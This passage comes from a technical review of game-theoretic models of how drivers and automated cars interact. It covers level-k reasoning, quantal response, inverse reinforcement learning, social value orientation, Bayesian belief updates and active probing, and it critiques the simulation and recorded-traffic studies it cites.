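where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and γ discounts later rewards.

Li and colleagues built these drivers to test automated cars. They tried two planners, one that treats the car as a Stackelberg leader and one that compares 49 sequences of two actions. In traffic with only level-0 drivers, who never change lane, no other car entered the automated car's safety zone under either planner. In a mixture of 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, such violations were frequent with both planners. With 20 cars on the road, the better planner had a violation in 31.8% of the 200-second runs, and tuning reduced this only to 27.5%.

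### Traffic of the wrong level

*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) models junctions without traffic lights. Its level-0 driver treats other vehicles as stationary obstacles, and so drives on as if everyone else will give way. As in the merge game, this makes level-1 drivers cautious and level-2 drivers assertive. In simulations with three cars, mixtures of the two levels generally resolved their conflicts. Three level-1 drivers could wait for each other indefinitely and three level-2 drivers could collide, although a different starting position often made the order clear. Across 2,000 runs with random starts, level-2 cars succeeded least often when the other cars were also level-2.

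Köprülü and Yıldız (2021), in *Act to Reason*, measured the effect at a simulated motorway merge with the layout of Interstate 80 near Emeryville. They ran 1,050 simulations for each combination, with 4 to 28 vehicles. The table gives the share of runs in which the test car crashed.

| Surrounding traffic | Level-1 car | Level-2 car | Level-3 car |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level below the car | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
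| Same level as the car | 20.7% | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| Random mixture of levels 0 to 3 | 37.1% | 3.9% | 6.1% |

Every car did worse among drivers of its own level than among those it had trained with, and the level-1 car did almost 14 times worse. The merge game explains only part of this. About 90% of the level-1 car's crashes in mixed traffic were collisions with the car in front, and only 10% came from merging into another car. The level-1 car had practised only among simple level-0 cars, so it had probably learned too little about how other traffic slows down. The results show that a strategy can fail outside its training traffic, which is a broader problem than two drivers disagreeing about who goes first.

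### Estimating another driver's level

An automated car can avoid some of these failures by working out which level each driver belongs to. Tian and colleagues' car stores a probability for each level and updates it every quarter of a second. It compares the other driver's action with the action that each level would have taken. If all levels predict the same action, the probabilities stay as they are. Otherwise, the level k with the closest prediction gets

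p(k) = (1 − β) · P(k) + β,

where P(k) is its previous probability and β, set to 0.6, controls the speed of learning. The other levels keep their values, and the car then rescales everything to add up to 1.

Suppose the car initially assigns a 50% probability to the other driver being level 1 and 50% to level 2, and the other driver then slows as a level-1 driver would. The value for level 1 rises to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8, while the value for level 2 stays at 0.5. Rescaling the two values to sum to 1 gives level 1 a probability of 62%. Three more matching actions raise it to 69%, 74% and 77%. The update depends only on which level's prediction was closest, so braking hard counts no more than slowing slightly.

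The car then plans as if each driver were certain to be at the most probable level, which can be as risky as committing to the most likely order of passing. Tian and colleagues' cars travel at 5 metres per second or less, which leaves more room to recover from a wrong guess.

Their adaptive car handled combinations of drivers that fixed-level cars had failed to handle. It also did better overall than a simple rule-based car in a simulated district of Los Angeles with four junctions. In one failure, it met a cautious level-1 driver at a roundabout and both waited. The adaptive car eventually went, but so late that the researchers counted the run as a deadlock. They suggested a larger β so that the car would recognise the other driver's style sooner. All the surrounding drivers belonged to the two levels the car knew about, so the tests show that it can tell those levels apart, but not whether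 people fit either one.

*Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sankar and Han, 2019) describes a car that weights the reward expected under each possible level of reasoning by that level's probability. The car first assumes that every other driver is an aggressive level-0 driver, and shrinks its safety margin as evidence of caution accumulates. One part of the margin is fixed and covers errors in the car's model of how vehicles move. The other part covers uncertainty about the driver and is proportional to the probability that the driver is level-0. If the two parts start at 0.5 and 2 metres, the total margin falls from 2.5 metres to 1 metre when that probability falls to 25%.

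Every half second, Köprülü and Yıldız's dynamic driver uses a second neural network to choose whether to act as a level-1, level-2 or level-3 driver, without estimating anyone else's level. The chosen strategy then picks the driving action. They trained this network in random mixtures of levels 0 to 3, where it crashed in 1.5% of runs, compared with 3.9% for the best fixed level. It crashed in 1.2% of runs among other dynamic drivers, which is better evidence of adaptability because it had not trained in that kind of traffic. Köprülü and Yıldız describe these drivers as more human-like, but a lower crash rate doesn't establish that. Even a 1.2% crash rate is far too high for a real motorway.

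### Quantal response

Level-k players may predict each other wrongly, but they still choose the best reply to their prediction. *Quantal response*, the rule that Fisac and colleagues' hierarchical planner used for its modelled human, allows mistakes in the choice itself. A player takes action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λ·U(a)) / Σ exp(λ·U(a′)),

where U(a) is the expected payoff of a, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and λ is the precision parameter. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random. As λ grows, the player becomes ever more certain to take the best action.

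The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the *quantal response equilibrium*, in which every player follows this rule and the expected payoffs account for everyone else's mistakes. Players still predict each other correctly, but they predict how likely each action is. *EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to traffic games with many moves by replacing U(a) with the total future reward of an action.

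In the merge game, if the other car goes with probability p, going is worth 4 − 103p more than yielding. In the symmetric equilibrium, both cars therefore go with the same probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(4 − 103p))).

At λ = 1, each driver goes with a probability of about 0.065. Going is then worth −4.6 and yielding −1.9, so going is a mistake, though not a rare one.

| Precision λ | Chance that each car goes | Exactly one goes | Both yield | Both go |
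|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 30% | 67% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 12% | 87% | 0.42% |
| 10 | 4.2% | 8.0% | 92% | 0.18% |
| Nash (mixed) | 3.9% | 7.5% | 92% | 0.15% |

At λ = 1, crashes are almost three times as common as in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Two lopsided equilibria also exist at this precision. In each, one car goes about 98% of the time and the other almost never does, so allowing for mistakes does not determine which car goes first.

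The formula makes serious mistakes much rarer than minor ones. At λ = 1, a driver who is sure that the other will yield still hesitates 1.8% of the time, but a driver who is sure that the other will go almost never causes a crash by going too. This is a reasonable model of misjudgement but a poor one of inattention, because a driver who has not seen the other car does not weigh up the consequences of hitting it.

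Quantal response also works when one driver moves first. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (the 2026 cut-in study) models a driver who cuts in ahead of another. The driver behind yields or keeps going with probabilities from the formula, and the leader weights the two outcomes by those probabilities. In the walking-pace merge game, where a clash has a payoff of −5, a follower with λ = 0.5 who sees the leader go would go anyway 12% of the time. Going is therefore worth about 1.2 to the leader, instead of the 2 it would be worth if the follower always yielded.

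### How much depends on level 0?

Albaba and Yildiz call level-0 the anchoring policy because every higher level derives from it. Changing this policy in the merge game can reverse the action at every level.

| Level-0 rule | Level-1 | Level-2 | Crashes under cognitive hierarchy (average 1.5 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes | Yields | Goes | 5.0% |
| Chooses at random | Yields | Goes | 1.2% |
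| Always yields | Goes | Yields | 11.2% |

Traffic studies define the level-0 driver differently. Li and colleagues' level-0 driver keeps its lane and brakes for the car ahead, while Tian and colleagues' treats moving cars as parked. Saying that most drivers are level-1 therefore means little unless the level-0 rule is also given. The levels found in laboratory games may not carry over to driving either, because players in those games had a different level-0 rule.

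Recorded driving can be used to correct these strategies. Wang and colleagues trained level-1 and level-2 drivers by reinforcement learning, then adjusted them to match human choices in motorway recordings. In 20-second simulations among rule-based cars, their driver crashed in 0.4% of runs, compared with 2.3% for an earlier level-k driver and 2.2% for one that only imitated people. Lower speed may explain some of the improvement over the earlier level-k driver (29.4 metres per second against 32.2), but it cannot explain the improvement over the imitator, which was slightly slower.

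However, their level-2 drivers also have a reward term that level-1 drivers lack, for how a driver's actions affect the cars behind. Differences between the levels could therefore come from depth of reasoning, concern for others, or both. They also use the Poisson formula to vary the drivers' social preferences rather than how many steps the drivers reason.

*ReWAM* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learns from recordings how road users respond to each other. It first predicts how the scene ahead will develop. One network then proposes a path for the automated car, and another proposes paths for up to ten other road users. At each level, the networks propose paths in response to those from the level below. On NAVSIM, a planning benchmark that uses recorded drives, the score rose from 90.03 out of 100 at level 1 to 90.48 at level 2 and 90.64 at level 4, and a fifth level did not improve it.

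Ma and colleagues' system outscored the one it was built on by the most, 4.59 points, in the 4.6% of scenes with the most interaction. It also scored 1.52 points higher in scenes with no interaction, so some of the improvement comes from something other than handling interaction better. NAVSIM replays the other vehicles' recorded movements, so it cannot test whether those drivers would have responded as predicted.

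ReWAM uses the term level-k more loosely. Ma and colleagues train every level to reproduce the same recorded driving, so a higher level is another round of refinement, not a different kind of driver. They also assume that the recorded drivers were best-responding to one another, which reintroduces the equilibrium assumption through the training data. The small gain after level 2 is therefore weak evidence of how many steps people reason.

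### Can the precision parameter explain away any error?

With only two actions, quantal response can match any frequency of the better action between 50% and 100%. If going is worth 4 more than yielding and drivers go 80% of the time, λ = 0.35 fits. If the modeller wrongly sets the advantage at 2, λ = 0.69 fits just as well. A good fit in one situation therefore cannot show that the payoffs are right, and λ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the payoffs.

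One test of λ is whether a single value works in different situations. Pham and colleagues estimated λ from recorded traffic and got about 9.1 for motorway merges and 5.4 for unprotected left turns. People may make more mistakes when turning left, or the model may omit something that matters there, so that its effect appears as error. Separate values improved the fit by 6% over a single value of 10. An estimate from one collection of recordings fitted another 8% less well, so λ seems to carry over between collections, though not perfectly.

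*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) builds the variation into its model, which learns a separate precision for each range of distances to the point where the two paths cross. The reasoning is that drivers' sense of risk changes as they approach that point. This is plausible, but each extra value can also mask a mistake in the payoffs, so the model needs testing on encounters that were not used to fit it.

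Another reply is to model specific human limits instead of general noise. *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (2025) uses hypergames, in which players can have different ideas of the game they are playing. Its human drivers sort others into broad types, such as aggressive or conservative, and miss small changes. Rahmani and colleagues think parameters with a psychological meaning are practical because they let a test engineer build a particular kind of driver, such as a distracted one who tolerates high risk. They suggest estimating the mix of reasoning levels from everyday traffic in the same way.

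## How can a car work out what another driver wants?

Almost every model described so far needs the players' payoffs as an input. An automated car knows only its own. Its sensors measure another car's position and speed, but not how much the other driver minds braking or arriving late. These preferences have to be inferred from how people drive. Researchers estimate typical payoffs from recordings in advance, and the car adjusts them to the individual driver during an encounter.

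### Payoffs from recorded driving

A planner starts with payoffs and looks for good driving. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Sadigh and colleagues used to model the human driver, starts with recorded driving and looks for payoffs that would explain it. The researcher lists features of a drive that might matter, such as time lost, hard acceleration and closeness to other cars. The reward of a drive τ is a weighted sum of these features,

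r(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + …,

and the weights w are unknown. Since people do not always choose the best drive, the widely used *maximum-entropy* version assumes only that better drives are more likely:

P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Σ exp(r(τ′)).

This is quantal response with the precision parameter absorbed into the weights. The computer searches for the weights that make the recorded drives as probable as possible.

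For example, a driver behind a slow lorry can stay there or overtake, which saves time but takes a burst of hard acceleration. In recordings, the driver overtakes 80% of the time when overtaking saves 4 seconds and 50% of the time when it saves 2. Under the formula, the logarithm of the odds of overtaking equals the difference in reward, so 4w_time − w_burst = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and 2w_time − w_burst = 0. The solution is w_time ≈ 0.69 per second saved and w_burst ≈ 1.39 per burst, so this driver values avoiding one burst as much as saving two seconds. Recordings of only one situation would give one equation, which is not enough to find both weights.

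A real drive contains dozens of steering and acceleration choices, so the sum in the formula covers too many alternatives to compute. Researchers often approximate the reward near the recorded drive with a quadratic function, for which the sum can be computed exactly.

### Why fitting one driver at a time misleads

The lorry in the example does not react to the driver behind it. When two drivers do react to each other, a common shortcut is to fit a model to one driver at a time, treating the other's recorded path as if it had been fixed in advance.

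The two-step gap-sharing game shows how an observer can misjudge a driver's preferences. Cars with feedback strategies each change speed by 0.31 in the first step and 0.46 in the second, although a given change is equally uncomfortable in either step. An observer who treats car 2's changes as a fixed plan would expect car 1 to make two equal changes. To explain the smaller first change, the observer would have to conclude that car 1's driver finds an early change 1.5 times as uncomfortable as a late one. The driver actually held back because car 2 would make up part of the shortfall.

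Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, measured this kind of error in a simple simulation of two agents who move towards a goal and prefer to coordinate their movements. They generated 2,000 runs from known weights and then tried to recover the weights. For one of the agents, the results were:

| Weight on | True value | Fitted one at a time | Fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
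| Reaching the goal | 0.40 | about 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Low effort | 1.50 | about 1.03 | 1.50 |
| Coordinating | 2.50 | about 1.95 | 2.50 |

Estimating the weights one agent at a time gave values between 61% and 78% of the true ones, so no single scaling factor corrects them all. The opposite shortcut, which treats both agents as if a single controller chose their actions, gave weights about half as large as the true ones, and it cannot represent two agents who want different things. These results come from a simulation much simpler than real traffic, and Muench and colleagues left recorded driving for later work.

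### Inverse games

An *inverse game* is the problem of finding payoffs for all players at once, under which their recorded movement would be an equilibrium. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, wrote it as

maximise p(y | x, u) over θ, x and u, such that (x, u) is a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs θ.

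Here y stands for the noisy measurements, x for the true positions and speeds, u for everyone's steering and acceleration, and θ for the payoff weights. The computer first finds physically possible paths that match the measurements. It then adds the equilibrium conditions and adjusts the paths, controls and weights together until those conditions hold. The equilibrium assumption helps clean up the data, because a wobble that no player had reason to make is probably measurement error.

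Peters and colleagues tested this on simulated encounters between two cars. Each car's cost function had five weights, for reaching its goal, keeping away from the other car, speed, steering and acceleration. The data covered 25 seconds of a single encounter, with 40 random sets of measurements at each of 22 noise levels. The comparison method reconstructed the paths first and then estimated the weights. In 104 of the 880 cases, the researchers could not solve the game defined by its weights, so they could not use them to make predictions. This happened in 218 cases when the measurements left out the cars' speeds. The joint method produced usable weights every time, and it was also more accurate in a five-car motorway game.

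These recordings came from open-loop equilibria, in which each driver follows a fixed plan, as the method assumes. People who react to each other may not follow fixed plans. In the two-step gap-sharing game, an inverse game that assumes they do would make the same 1.5-fold error as the one-at-a-time fit. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* extends the approach to feedback strategies. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) drops the assumption of perfect rationality and estimates drivers' reasoning levels along with their payoffs.

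A moving car needs to work out what another driver wants before their encounter ends. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (2023) describes a method that can do this from only the beginning of an interaction. Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, combined inference and planning in one loop. At each step, their planner uses the last second of movement to improve its estimate of each driver's target lane and preferred speed, solves the game with these estimates, and carries out the first action of the solution.

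Liu and colleagues tested their planner in 100 simulated merges with seven cars. The other cars again followed the kind of equilibrium that the planner assumed. A planner that expected every car to keep its present speed collided in 43 runs. One that solved the game but assumed that each driver wanted to keep their initial lane and speed collided in 8. One that inferred preferences with Peters and colleagues' method collided in 7, and the new planner collided in 1. Most of the improvement therefore came from treating the merge as a game, and inferring preferences with the older method helped little. Liu and colleagues credit the new planner's further improvement to firm limits, such as a minimum distance between cars, which the older method's inference leaves out. The calculation took 0.08 seconds with three cars but 0.68 seconds with seven, too slow for planning ten times a second. A neural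 network that supplied a first guess cut the seven-car time by more than 60%.

### Social value orientation

Some drivers open a gap for a stranger, at a small cost to themselves. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, describe this tendency with one number from social psychology, *social value orientation*. It is an angle φ that sets how a driver weighs their own payoff against the other driver's:

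utility = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × the other's payoff.

At 0 degrees the driver is egoistic and counts only their own payoff. At 45 degrees the driver is prosocial and weighs both payoffs equally, and at 90 degrees the driver is altruistic and counts only the other's. A driver at −45 degrees is competitive and wants to be as far ahead of the other as possible. According to Schwarting and colleagues, laboratory studies classify roughly 40% of people as individualistic and 50% as prosocial. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the most common test of these preferences is the ring measure, in which people choose between ways of sharing money with someone else.

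In the merge game, letting the other go first is worth −cos φ + 2 sin φ, and going first is worth 2 cos φ − sin φ. A driver prefers to let the other go first only when φ exceeds 45 degrees. Prosocial drivers still have to settle who goes, since both orders remain equilibria for any angle from 0 to 90 degrees, and two altruists may each wait for the other. At −45 degrees, the formula absurdly implies that a competitive driver would rather crash than yield, because a crash is equally bad for both drivers while yielding leaves the competitive driver 3 behind. Schwarting and colleagues' planner avoids such plans by treating safety as a constraint instead of another payoff.

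The angle matters more smoothly in the gap-sharing game, where each car's speed change equals 1 + tan φ times the gap that stays missing. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) analyses games of this quadratic kind. If both drivers have the same angle, the equilibria are:

| Angle of both drivers | Each car's change | Missing gap | Each car's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|
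| −45° (competitive) | 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0° (egoistic) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 45° (prosocial) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 60° | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

Two prosocial drivers reach the best joint outcome, but at angles above 45 degrees they make more effort than the gap is worth. When a prosocial driver meets an egoistic one, the prosocial driver changes speed by 1 and incurs a penalty of 1.25, while the egoistic driver changes speed by 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.5.

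Schwarting and colleagues estimate the angle from the driver's movement. For each candidate angle, the computer predicts the path the driver would take in equilibrium, and angles whose predictions lie closer to the real path become more likely. The researchers applied this to 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101, using reward functions they had learned from human driving by inverse reinforcement learning. The errors below are average squared distances between predicted and actual positions, relative to the first method.

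| Prediction method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep their lane | 1.000 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle estimated throughout the merge | 0.753 |

The last method cut the squared error by 25%, so the typical distance error fell by about 13%. Most of the gain came from the angle, since the game between selfish drivers improved on the baseline by only 5%.

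It is less clear that the angle measures personality. In one of the merges, the driver in the lane first looked egoistic, then prosocial while dropping back to open a gap, then egoistic again once the other car had joined. A personality trait should not change twice in a few seconds, so the angle may partly describe the situation or absorb whatever the reward function leaves out. The same doubt applies to the finding that merging drivers were significantly more competitive than the others (P < 0.002). Drivers whose lane is about to end have an urgent reason to push in, and if the rewards understate that urgency, it will show up as competitiveness in the fitted angle. Muench and colleagues add that the rewards came from a fit that treated other cars as non-reacting obstacles, the same shortcut that distorted the weights in their own simulations.

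### Updating a belief during an encounter

A car can also work with a short list of driver types, such as assertive and courteous, and keep a probability for each. This set of probabilities is its *belief*. After seeing the driver take action a, the car updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) = P(a | θ) · b(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) · b(θ′),

where θ is a type and P(a | θ) is the probability that a driver of that type would act this way. A quantal response model can supply these probabilities.

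Suppose the car starts with a 50% probability that the driver is assertive. The driver then fails to slow, which has a probability of 0.8 for an assertive driver and 0.2 for a courteous one. The probability that the driver is assertive rises to 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%. It reaches 94% after a second such observation and 98.5% after a third. If the driver slows each time instead, the probability that they are courteous rises in the same way. In the merge game, a car should go only if the other yields with a probability above 96%. So even if courteous drivers always yield, the car must see the driver slow three times before it should go.

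This arithmetic treats each observation as independent evidence. A driver who is looking at a phone will fail to slow for several seconds, whatever their type, so the second and third observations add little information. A car that doesn't account for this will become overconfident in its estimate of the driver's type.

### Bayesian games

A belief about types turns the encounter into a *Bayesian game*, in which each player knows its own type and the others know only how probable each type is. A strategy gives an action for every type the player might be. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, no player, whatever its type, can raise its expected payoff, averaged over the others' possible types, by changing only its own action.

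Suppose that in the merge game B is courteous with probability q. A courteous B gets 3 from yielding whatever A does, and all other payoffs are unchanged. In one equilibrium, A goes first and both types of B yield. In another, A yields, an ordinary B goes and a courteous B yields too. Yielding is a best response for A in the second equilibrium as long as q is below about 96%. At q = 50%, A averages −1.5 in this equilibrium because both cars wait half of the time. A would average 0.5 if it could see B's type, go ahead of courteous drivers and yield to ordinary ones.

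Computing such equilibria for real vehicles is hard because the number of possible combinations of types grows quickly with the number of drivers. Six drivers with two types each have 64 combinations. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, treat every type of every driver as a separate player, so the six drivers become twelve players. Types can stand for intentions, such as turning left or going straight, or for styles, such as aggressive or conservative. They show that, under mild assumptions, the result is a potential game, and their algorithm solves parts of it in parallel. The algorithm planned in real time and scaled better with the number of players than existing methods.

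The method assumes that all drivers assign the same probabilities to everyone's types. Huang and colleagues justify this by saying that everyone can see the same past movements. In traffic, drivers have often seen different movements, so someone who has followed a van for ten minutes knows more about its driver than someone who has just come off a slip road.

### Planning for several futures at once

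The car does not have to choose its whole path while it is still unsure. In *contingency planning*, it keeps one shared first move and prepares a different continuation for each possibility. It minimises

J₀(u₀) + Σ b(θ) · J_θ(u₀, u_θ),

where u₀ is the shared first move, u_θ is the continuation for type θ, J₀ and J_θ are the costs of these parts, and b(θ) is the belief. The first move has to be the same in every branch because the car doesn't yet know which branch it is in.

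If a car in A's position thinks B is equally likely to go or to yield, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49 for going at once and −1.5 for yielding at once. The car could instead ease off for a moment, which lowers its payoff by 0.5, and choose after seeing what B does. The expected payoff of that plan is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 0.5 = 0. The advantage depends on waiting long enough to be fairly sure what B will do. If B slows once and the car is only 80% sure that B will yield, the expected payoff of going is still −18.4.

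In a contingency game, the other drivers' responses also differ from branch to branch. Huang and colleagues say earlier methods for solving these games are far too slow to run in real time with many road users. They show that these games are also potential games, which should make them easier to solve.

### How much is it worth to know a driver's traits?

In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) measured the benefit of inferring other drivers' traits by comparing planners given different amounts of information. An automated car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a simulated four-lane motorway. The other drivers ranged from timid to aggressive in traits such as desired speed, preferred following distance and politeness. One planner was given all of these traits, and another treated every driver as average.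 Two more estimated the traits from the drivers' movement, one planning for the single most likely estimate and the other for the whole range of possibilities.

When both planners caused an average of half a hard-braking event per run, the all-knowing one reached the left lane 9.0 seconds (50%) sooner than the one that assumed every driver was average. When both took 10 seconds, the all-knowing planner caused 50% fewer hard-braking events.

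How much of this benefit a car could obtain depended on how strongly the traits were correlated. When they were independent, planning for the whole range of possibilities closed about half of the gap, and planning for the most likely estimate hardly helped. When one degree of aggressiveness determined every trait, both methods closed the gap completely, and with a correlation of 0.75 they closed most of it. This is because drivers spend most of their time near the speed they want, so a car can easily see their desired speed but learns little about how they will react when someone moves in front of them. It can infer the reaction from the speed only if fast drivers also tend to be impolite.

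*Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) reports a harder test, with three lane changes in quick succession. Compared with simpler planners, planning that accounted for drivers' hidden traits typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%. In the 2017 study, the planner predicted the other cars with the same formulas that moved them. Real drivers do not follow a known formula, so the study's figures are probably closer to an upper limit than to what a car would gain on a real road.

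### Probing

If watching a driver does not reveal how they react, the car can test them with an action that different types of driver respond to differently. In the belief-update example, both types drive the same way while the car stays in its own lane, so the car's belief remains at 50% for each type. If the car edges towards the line, an assertive driver fails to slow with a probability of 0.8 and a courteous one with a probability of 0.2, so a single response raises the belief in one of the types to 80%.

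Sadigh and colleagues added an information term to their planner's objective so that the car would choose, by itself, actions that reveal what another driver is like. They report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that this estimated a driver's style or attentiveness significantly better than passive observation, and that it made the car more efficient. One behaviour that emerged was inching forward at an intersection to see whether the other driver would let the car through.

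Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulate a case in which watching a driver fails to reveal the speed they want. A human driver wants to travel at 25 metres per second but is stuck behind an automated car doing 20. If the automated car only watches, it infers that the driver wants to go 20. In the simulation, the car instead assigned a probability to each of 30 possible desired speeds. In alternate five-second periods, it chose the actions that would change these probabilities the most, given how it predicted the driver would respond. After 50 seconds, its best estimate was 23.56 metres per second, compared with 19.86 for a car that only watched.

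The car then used the estimate to decide whether to influence the driver. If the estimate was above 23 metres per second, the car would slow down in front of the human to push them into the faster lane. The probing car's estimate took nearly a minute to pass this threshold, and exceeded it by only about half a metre per second. The simulated human followed a standard car-following formula with fixed traits, whereas a real person might lose patience before then or react to being probed.

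Ji, Pan and colleagues extended probing to groups in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025), although with a robot among pedestrians and not in traffic. Sadigh and colleagues' nested optimisation takes a lot of computation even for one person. Ji and colleagues instead used a neural network to predict how people with different personalities will move, which lets the robot probe tens of people at once. In simulation, its errors about their personalities were 29.2% smaller than with passive watching, and its uncertainty was 79.9% smaller. The two figures use different scales, but the much larger drop in uncertainty may mean the robot was overconfident. Ji and colleagues had to make the robot less aggressive to keep people comfortable. A car faces the same trade-off between learning about people and keeping them comfortable, because its probes slow down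 or unsettle drivers who never agreed to them.

### Can behaviour reveal payoffs uniquely?

A car generally cannot work out what another driver wants, because multiplying all of a driver's payoffs by the same positive number leaves their best choice unchanged. Peters and colleagues therefore fix the scale by making the payoff weights add up to 1. The ambiguity is harmless as long as nobody compares the sizes of two drivers' payoffs.

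A more practical problem is that a driver who never comes near another car gives no evidence of how much they value distance. In a simulated merge, Schwarting and colleagues' estimate of a driver's angle was inaccurate until the two cars began to interact. It then quickly approached the true value of 80 degrees and drifted away again after the merge.

Different motives can also produce identical behaviour. In the gap-sharing game, a prosocial driver at 45 degrees and an egoistic driver who finds speed changes half as uncomfortable both always contribute twice the missing gap. An observer of this game cannot tell them apart, however often they play and whatever the other car does. Watching them brake for a bend on an empty road would help, because only discomfort matters there.

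Recordings that mix several equilibria also make it harder to infer what drivers want. Suppose B goes first in half of the recorded merges and yields in the other half. A method that assumes a single equilibrium may conclude that B hardly cares who goes first, even though B cares a great deal and the drivers settled the order differently in different merges. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) identifies this mixing as an obstacle to recovering rewards and describes learning correct objectives for automated driving as an unsolved problem.

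A car may be able to predict another driver's movement without knowing their true payoffs. In simulations, the costs inferred in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games* also predicted movement well from starting positions that were not in the data. Peters and colleagues found that some weights matter much more for prediction than others, so an error in an unimportant one does little harm. But the wrong payoffs can lead to bad predictions when the situation changes. A car that mistakes the relaxed egoist for the prosocial driver will still predict the egoist correctly when they share a gap, but at a junction where yielding benefits only the other car, it will wrongly expect the egoist to stop.

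## Do human road users behave as the models predict?

A car can infer a driver's payoffs from their movements only if the driver makes choices as the model assumes. An inverse game, for instance, assumes that the recorded drivers were in equilibrium. Researchers check such assumptions by comparing models with recordings of ordinary traffic, or by running laboratory experiments with people, in which the researchers can control how each encounter starts.

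### Twenty-five models at one intersection

*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) compares 25 models of drivers at a busy junction with traffic lights in Waterloo, Canada. A drone filmed 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians around midday. For each car turning left or right, the researchers set up a new game every second between that car and the vehicles whose lanes crossed its path. This gave 12,526 games, each covering the next 5 seconds.

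Each driver in a game picks a manoeuvre, such as waiting for an oncoming car or starting the turn, and then a path that carries it out. The payoff combines distance from other vehicles (with a weight of 0.25), respect for pedestrians' right of way (0.5) and progress (0.25). The models fall into three families, according to how drivers pick a manoeuvre:

- *Level-0 drivers* consider only their own payoffs. Optimistic ones choose the manoeuvre with the best possible outcome, and cautious ones choose the manoeuvre whose worst outcome is least bad.
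- *Mixed populations* contain level-0 drivers and level-1 drivers who respond to them.
- *Nash drivers* play a pure Nash equilibrium but sometimes make mistakes, and costlier mistakes are rarer.

Within each family, the models also differ in the paths a driver imagines the other cars taking. A driver may imagine only one typical path for each car, that path plus the most extreme ones the lane and manoeuvre allow, or that path plus random variations on it.

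Nash models whose drivers imagined the extreme paths fitted the recordings best. Sarkar and Czarnecki tested prediction by estimating the models on three quarters of the data and scoring them on the rest, repeating this with 30 random splits. Nash models generally predicted best too, but the one whose drivers imagined a single path was the worst predictor of all 25. An equilibrium depends on every driver's payoffs, so a wrong guess about one path probably causes more error than in a level-0 model, which uses only one driver's payoffs. Sarkar and Czarnecki conclude that a planner with time to consider only one path per car should use a simpler model.

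This is weaker evidence of equilibrium reasoning than it may seem. The equilibrium covers only the choice of manoeuvre, because drivers in all 25 models choose their paths without considering anyone else's payoffs. The Nash model measures a driver's mistake against the nearest equilibrium. In the merge game, going and yielding each belong to one of the two pure equilibria, so neither counts as a mistake and the model gives each a 50% chance. A good fit can therefore show that drivers avoid manoeuvres that would be mistakes in every equilibrium, but not that two drivers are playing the same equilibrium.

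The driver's situation affected the results more than the choice of model. The precision parameter, which is higher when drivers stay closer to a model's solution, was on average about 166 higher for cars in the middle of a right turn and 136 higher when the light was red or amber. By comparison, the highest overall value for any model was 191. Among cars that accelerated or braked hard, an optimistic level-0 model did slightly better than any Nash model. Pham and colleagues' estimates of precision also differed between merges and left turns.

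### A better level-0 driver

A level-0 driver who always assumes the best outcome seems too simple for real traffic. In *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) replaced this driver with two types that still ignore other people's payoffs but respond to the situation. An accommodating driver waits if waiting is safe enough and otherwise proceeds, while a non-accommodating driver proceeds if that is safe enough and otherwise waits. The safety threshold varies from driver to driver, on a scale from −1 to 1.

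Sarkar and colleagues tested these rules on 1,678 games between a turning car and an oncoming one, from the Waterloo recordings and from recordings at German intersections. The table shows the share of games in which each model could reproduce what the drivers did. The researchers could choose each driver's safety threshold separately for each game.

| Model | Waterloo, left turns (1,103 games) | Waterloo, right turns (311) | Germany, left turns (187) | Germany, right turns (77) |
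|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic level-0 | 33% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Accommodating level-0 | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
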